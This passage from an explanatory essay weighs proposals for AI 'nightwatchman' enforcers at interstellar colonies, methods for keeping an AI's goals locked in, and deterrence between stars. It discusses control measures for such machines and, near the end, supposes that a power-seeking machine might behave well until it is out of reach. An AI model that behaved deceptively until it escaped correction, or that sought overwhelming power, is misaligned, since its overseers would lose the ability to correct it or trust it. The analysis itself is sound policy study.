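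Cockell also warns that settlers may need so many laws and political mechanisms to protect their freedom that these safeguards become a kind of despotism themselves. For example, the two states might install cameras to keep anyone from tampering with the enforcer, and would then have a record of everyone who goes near it.

A narrow remit is simpler. The states could let the enforcer act only against listed breaches, with listed responses, and require both signatures to add more. But if only software limits when the enforcer can close a valve, someone could change the software and close it for any reason. It is safer to give the enforcer no physical connection to equipment outside its remit, so that it could not cut off the air even if someone captured it. However, if A found a new way to cheat using equipment that the enforcer could not reach, the states might have to wait for another lock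 to arrive from Earth.

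## Enforcers sent to other stars

Colonists at the nearest star would wait about 21 years for another lock from Earth, even if it travelled on Torres's quarter-light-speed ship. Forethought, a research organisation, proposes sending the enforcer with the first ship and giving it lasting power over the colony. It calls this enforcer a nightwatchman, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people and property and enforces contracts.

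The proposal develops a remark in a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. As Forethought quotes it, every probe sent to colonise another star might have to carry a nightwatchman, to stop the colony from seizing resources that belong to others. *AI 2040* is a scenario that the project recommends but does not predict, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the team kept its ideas about dividing up the galaxies out of the main text because it worried that Washington policymakers would find them too strange.

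### Why punishment would come too late

If a civilisation conquered a galaxy where others already lived, neighbouring galaxies might not find out for millions of years. Even then, Forethought expects each of them to strengthen its own defences and leave the punishment to someone else, because punishing a conqueror would be difficult and take a lot of resources. Finding out sooner would not make them more willing to do it.

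Conquest may be rare if stars are much easier to defend than to attack. Forethought is more concerned about three things that a colony could do without conquering anyone:

- It could race for unclaimed stars, wasting huge amounts of energy to launch more and faster probes than its rivals.
- It could set off a physical disaster that spreads. In vacuum decay, a hypothetical example, empty space changes to a more stable state, and the change expands at the speed of light and destroys every particle it reaches.
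- It could create suffering on an enormous scale, and the defences that kept it safe from conquest would also keep out anyone who wanted to stop it.

Punishment is useless against vacuum decay because nobody in its path would survive to punish anyone. They would have no warning either, since light from the accident would arrive at the same moment as the destruction.

The danger grows with the number of colonies. Jordan Stone's *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a civilisation with 100 billion settled star systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century. If each system had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing such a disaster, about 100 would cause one.

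That calculation assumes such disasters are possible. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about 25% that anyone could ever trigger vacuum decay deliberately. Stone's estimate of the chance that some danger of this kind is real and could destroy a galactic civilisation varies from day to day, between 20% and 70%. The calculation also treats the colonies as independent. If advanced civilisations tend to reach the same moral conclusions, as Stone thinks they might, few or none would take the risk. The worries about racing and suffering don't depend on unknown physics, so they are a firmer basis for the proposal.

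### What a nightwatchman would do

Forethought leaves many details open but sketches how the system would work:

1. People agree on a short code that protects property and forbids destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering. They may delay expansion until they have made nearly all the important technological discoveries and know what the code must cover.
2. Every probe that leaves the solar system carries a nightwatchman.
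3. In the new colony, the nightwatchman keeps enough power to win any conflict. It monitors heavy industry and makes sure that any new superintelligence is either loyal to it or unable to interfere with it.
4. It lets no probe leave unless the probe carries a copy of the nightwatchman and obeys the rules against racing.
5. It checks how the colonists use computers and other resources, and stops anything that the code forbids.
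6. It accepts changes to the code from a legitimate authority, such as a vote of everyone, and warnings about newly discovered dangers.

Colonists could also ask the enforcer to uphold contracts, and it might collect taxes for shared projects such as scientific research. They would govern themselves in everything else.

Forethought warns that a colony founded without a nightwatchman might outrun or overpower one sent later, so the order of departure matters. It would let probes leave without a nightwatchman only if they are very slow or cannot build copies of themselves.

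A single escape could undo the fourth step, because a probe that left without a nightwatchman could found any number of colonies that also lacked one. Forethought therefore asks for reliability high enough that the expected number of failures, across all colonies and the whole future, is far below one. With 100 billion colonies, keeping that number to 0.01 would require each nightwatchman to have at most a one-in-10-trillion chance of ever failing.

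Forethought hopes to achieve this with backups, error correction and formally verified software, meaning software mathematically proven to meet its specification. The proof would not show that the specification was right, and false sensor readings could trigger the wrong action in even a perfect program as easily as in a lock on Mars.

Changing the code would be extremely slow. In a galaxy 100,000 light-years across, votes from the edge would take 50,000 years to reach the centre for counting, and the result would take another 50,000 years to travel back. A lease renewed from Earth would offer little protection, because a colony 1,000 light-years away would need one that lasted more than 1,000 years. Forethought accepts that the expansion of the universe will eventually put distant settlements beyond the reach of any message.

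### Earl and Andy

Forethought illustrates contract enforcement with Earl, on Earth, and Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy. News takes two million years to travel between them. Andy wants more hedonium, a hypothetical material organised to produce as much happiness as possible, and Earl wants more digital copies of himself. Each agrees to spend some of his resources on what the other wants. Both could gain if, for instance, Earl wanted copies far away in case something happened to the ones at home.

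Andy could cheat by running hedonium on the computers he had promised to Earl's copies. From a distance, hedonium and the copies would probably look the same. Even if Earl could tell them apart, he would have made hedonium for two million years before he learned of the breach, and Andy's other trading partners might hear of it later still. Under the repeated-game condition, with payoffs of 3, 5 and 1, Earl's threat to stop making hedonium deters Andy only if Andy discounts the future by less than about 0.000035% a year.

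A nightwatchman in Andromeda could inspect Andy's computers and immediately make him keep his promise. Earl would have to trust it without hearing from it. If every nightwatchman had the same design, Earl could study the one at home to learn how Andy's would behave, though this would not show whether anyone had tampered with the one in Andromeda.

The contract would be very hard to correct. If someone on Earth discovered that hedonium felt nothing, Andy would not hear for two million years, and his nightwatchman would keep enforcing the original terms until then. Exchanging an offer and an acceptance would also take four million years, unless the parties signed before the colonists left.

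### Whether a machine could keep its purpose

A nightwatchman would have to enforce the same code long after the people who wrote it were gone. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that this will be feasible once AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They think an institution run by such AI could pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, though they do not claim that anyone will build one.

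Storing the goal is the easier part. A computer can keep several copies and use the majority version whenever they differ. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being wrong at any check, the majority of three is wrong 0.03% of the time, and the majority of eleven is wrong less than once in two billion checks. Keeping the copies in many places protects them from local accidents. The institution could also store whole AI minds that had learned its purpose in detail, and ask them about cases that its founders did not foresee.

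Perfect storage does not guarantee constant behaviour, because an AI system has to learn about the world to do its job, and learning might change what it wants. This is more likely if its goals are mixed in with the rest of its thinking, as human goals seem to be. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions:

- For each difficult decision, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original system and teaches it only what it needs to judge the case.
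- It gives several copies the same evidence in different orders. If their answers depend on the order, something is wrong.
- Copies that have learned little supervise the more experienced ones, which the institution often resets.
- It keeps its systems away from any argument that reliably changes their goals. In the extreme, it could halt all progress in philosophy and technology.

They think the argument about storage is solid but are less certain of the one about changing goals, because they cannot rule out every cause of change. They are most confident that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, since it could choose to stagnate. They think a trillion-year society is more likely than not to be possible, unless aliens interfere.

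A nightwatchman would have to be superintelligent to stay ahead of anything the colonists built. The institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe needs only AI of about human level, because it is already dominant and can suppress its rivals. For complex goals, Finnveden and colleagues also favour central interpretation as far as the speed of light allows. Nightwatchmen at different stars would have to interpret the code separately, and after a million years they might disagree about what counts as astronomical suffering.

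### Locking in the wrong code

Forethought lists among the main drawbacks of its plan that the methods for preserving a good code would preserve a bad one just as well. A code that is too broad or too hard to change could stop moral progress. Making it too narrow or too easy to change would let colonists find loopholes or rewrite it.

Property is a good example. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to the scenario's epilogue, in which people may sell their claims to distant galaxies. The wealthy can buy these claims with assets on Earth, so the distribution of wealth when advanced AI arrives could become permanent. A nightwatchman that protected property would defend that distribution for as long as it lasted. The essay suggests banning such sales, or releasing resources in stages so that people can correct mistakes between rounds. The *AI 2040* supplement mentions releasing 10%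 immediately, 10% after a century and 10% after a millennium. A nightwatchman could enforce either arrangement, so the objection is more to the choice of code than to the nightwatchman.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a similar proposal for keeping the peace on Earth, would have the machine block early claims to space altogether. It compares such claims to an imaginary treaty of 1700 in which England gave up Canada and received the rest of the Milky Way, when nobody who signed could have known what they were giving away. The major powers could amend or retire the machine by consensus, which would be much harder to reach between stars. Its rules would avoid naming the United States or China, because those countries might not be important a century later.

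Forethought suggests that nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once people have settled every reachable star and the galaxies have drifted out of contact. By then, a disaster in one galaxy could not spread to another, and most of the people who will ever live might be born later. But switching off would leave nobody to prevent a colony from creating suffering within its own galaxy.

### One design or many

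If all nightwatchmen were identical, a single bug could affect every colony at once. Forethought considers using very different designs to enforce the same code, but points out that each extra design increases the chance that at least one is flawed. The table assumes that each design independently has a 1% chance of a serious hidden flaw.

| Arrangement | Chance that enforcement is flawed in every colony | Chance that it is flawed somewhere |
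|---|---|---|
| One design everywhere | 1% | 1% |
| Ten designs, one in each colony | almost zero | 9.6% |
| The same three designs in every colony, deciding by majority | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The first column of percentages matters more for harm that stays within one colony, and ten designs are much safer than one against that kind of harm. A single design is safer against vacuum decay, because one unguarded colony could be enough to trigger it.

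Putting three designs in each colony does better on both measures, but only if their flaws are independent. Engineers who trained together may make the same mistake in all three. In the proposal for Earth, by contrast, one system chooses an action, a second checks that it is within the rules, and a third carries it out. The proposal also discusses an American and a Chinese machine that oversee each other, but does not settle what happens when they disagree.

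### Surveillance and the condition for support

A nightwatchman would have to detect superweapons, departing ships and attempts to blind it. Forethought thinks this could mean monitoring every large industrial facility in a star system, which some people would see as incompatible with freedom or privacy. The monitoring could be looser where less is at stake, as with taxes, because a few violations would not be catastrophic.

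Forethought would not trust any present government with this power, since tools for finding terrorists can also be used to find dissidents. It expects people will eventually be able to build AI systems that provably stay within a precise remit. Forethought would probably oppose its own plan if nobody can guarantee that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code.

That condition is hard to meet. Engineers could limit an enforcer on Mars by not connecting it to the air pumps, but this would not limit a nightwatchman, because a machine powerful enough to defeat the whole colony could seize the pumps at any time. The colonists' freedom would depend entirely on the machine's goals.

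### Stone's alternatives

Stone argues that colonies endanger the galaxy only if they are powerful, act independently and are spread widely through space. Changing any one of these conditions would reduce the danger, and three of Stone's options limit or monitor the colonies' power.

The first is a cap on how much any civilisation may own, set below what it would need to cause a galactic disaster. A dominant enforcer would hold enough resources to destroy anyone who exceeded the cap. The cap works only against disasters that take enormous energy, and several civilisations could get around it by pooling their resources. The enforcer would therefore have to police borders and communications. It would also have to spread its forces out to respond quickly, yet keep enough of them together to win. Stone worries that the enforcer might become corrupt, change its goals or cause the disaster itself.

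Civilisations could instead police one another, joining forces against any that exceeded the cap, since a neighbour that grew too strong might dominate them. But a few that thought the cap was foolish could combine their resources and break it. Stone expects this to happen often among billions of diverse civilisations. Forethought's doubt about who would give up resources to punish a distant conqueror applies here too.

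Stone also describes an idea from Jacob Watts for monitoring built into every civilisation's infrastructure. The system would alert others to a threat but have little power of its own, and it would instantly delete everything irrelevant. Stone thinks this would be practical with very advanced technology and could expose a dangerous project long before construction began.

An alarm helps only if someone can respond in time. If a colony 100 light-years away sent one to Earth, and Earth sent a ship at a quarter of the speed of light, the ship would arrive 500 years after the alarm was sent. That might be soon enough to stop a project that needed the energy of a whole star, but it would be far too late for victims of torture that began the day the alarm went out. They would need someone in their own star system with the power to intervene. That would again be close to a nightwatchman, though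 several people or machines could share the power.

### Deterrence between stars

Fear of retaliation might keep the peace without any enforcer. Torres expects deterrence to fail between stars, but Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, argues that it could work. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side will attack if both would be destroyed. Korhonen writes mainly about aliens but also applies the argument to colonies and their home worlds.

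To escape punishment, an attacker has to find all the essential targets, hit them hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to strike back and avoid an attack by some third civilisation. The chance of being punished is therefore

1 − (*P*₁ × *P*₂ × *P*₃ × *P*₄),

where each *P* is the chance of success at one of these tasks. An attacker who is 95% sure of each still has an 18.5% chance of being punished. At 90%, the chance is 34%.

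An attacker could punish a planet by hitting it with a one-tonne object travelling at half the speed of light. The impact would have the energy of 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half of Korhonen's figure for the world's nuclear stockpile. But the attacker would be acting on old information. If a million civilisations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light-years apart, so an attack would arrive at least 400 years after the signals that prompted it left the victim. In that time the victim might have founded colonies or built weapons.

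Survivors would be a lasting threat. At 1% growth a year, 5,000 people would become seven billion in about 1,400 years. (Korhonen gives a little over 700, which would take growth of 2%.)

The percentages are illustrative, because nobody has observed an interstellar war. Korhonen also assumes that attackers weigh risks and benefits, so the calculation hardly applies to an attacker that considers extermination a sacred duty.

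If Korhonen is right, Torres's interstellar wars are less likely, but Forethought's main worries remain. The threat of retaliation only deters attacks on victims that can strike back. A colony that tortures its own inhabitants has not attacked its neighbours, and vacuum decay leaves nobody to retaliate. The risk of retaliation would also discourage anyone from sending a fleet to punish a broken treaty, since the fleet would face much the same risk as any other attacker. And because Korhonen thinks a civilisation could verify little about a distant one without visiting it, inspectors would be most useful if they were already there.

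### What applies within the solar system

The case for prevention also applies on Mars to breaches that would be over before Earth could respond, such as sabotage of an air supply. Like the senders of a probe, A and B should install their locks before they settle, while each still needs the other's agreement. The treaty could include a smaller version of the rule about onward probes, requiring the same kind of locks on any ship A sent to found a second outpost on an asteroid. A bug shared by all the locks could also jam every fuel valve on Mars.

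A nightwatchman sent to another star needs overwhelming power because nobody could come in time if the colonists defeated it. On Mars, the commission could still punish A and send replacements, so the enforcer would not need such power and could be a set of simple locks on short leases. It should still be built carefully because its failure might kill a crew, but that failure would not release uncontrolled colonies across the galaxy.

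Neptune is an intermediate case. The commission could revoke a faulty enforcer's authority the same day, but a replacement might take 12 years. An outpost there would need spare enforcers almost as much as a colony at another star would.

Vacuum decay would be an exception, because Earth could not survive it or send help. Preventing it would require near-perfect enforcement even at nearby stars. Stone suggests that triggering it would take at least the energy of a star, which no early outpost could collect.

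The solar system could also serve as a testing ground. A reader who commented on Forethought's proposal suggests increasing everyone's resources tenfold at a time and studying what goes wrong before each new step. The reader estimates that about seven more steps would give people their full shares of a Dyson swarm, a vast collection of satellites that captures most of the Sun's energy. These trials could expose bad rules and faulty sensors while people could still repair them. They would be a weaker test of how a nightwatchman behaves once nobody can correct it, because a power-seeking machine might behave well until it was out of reach.
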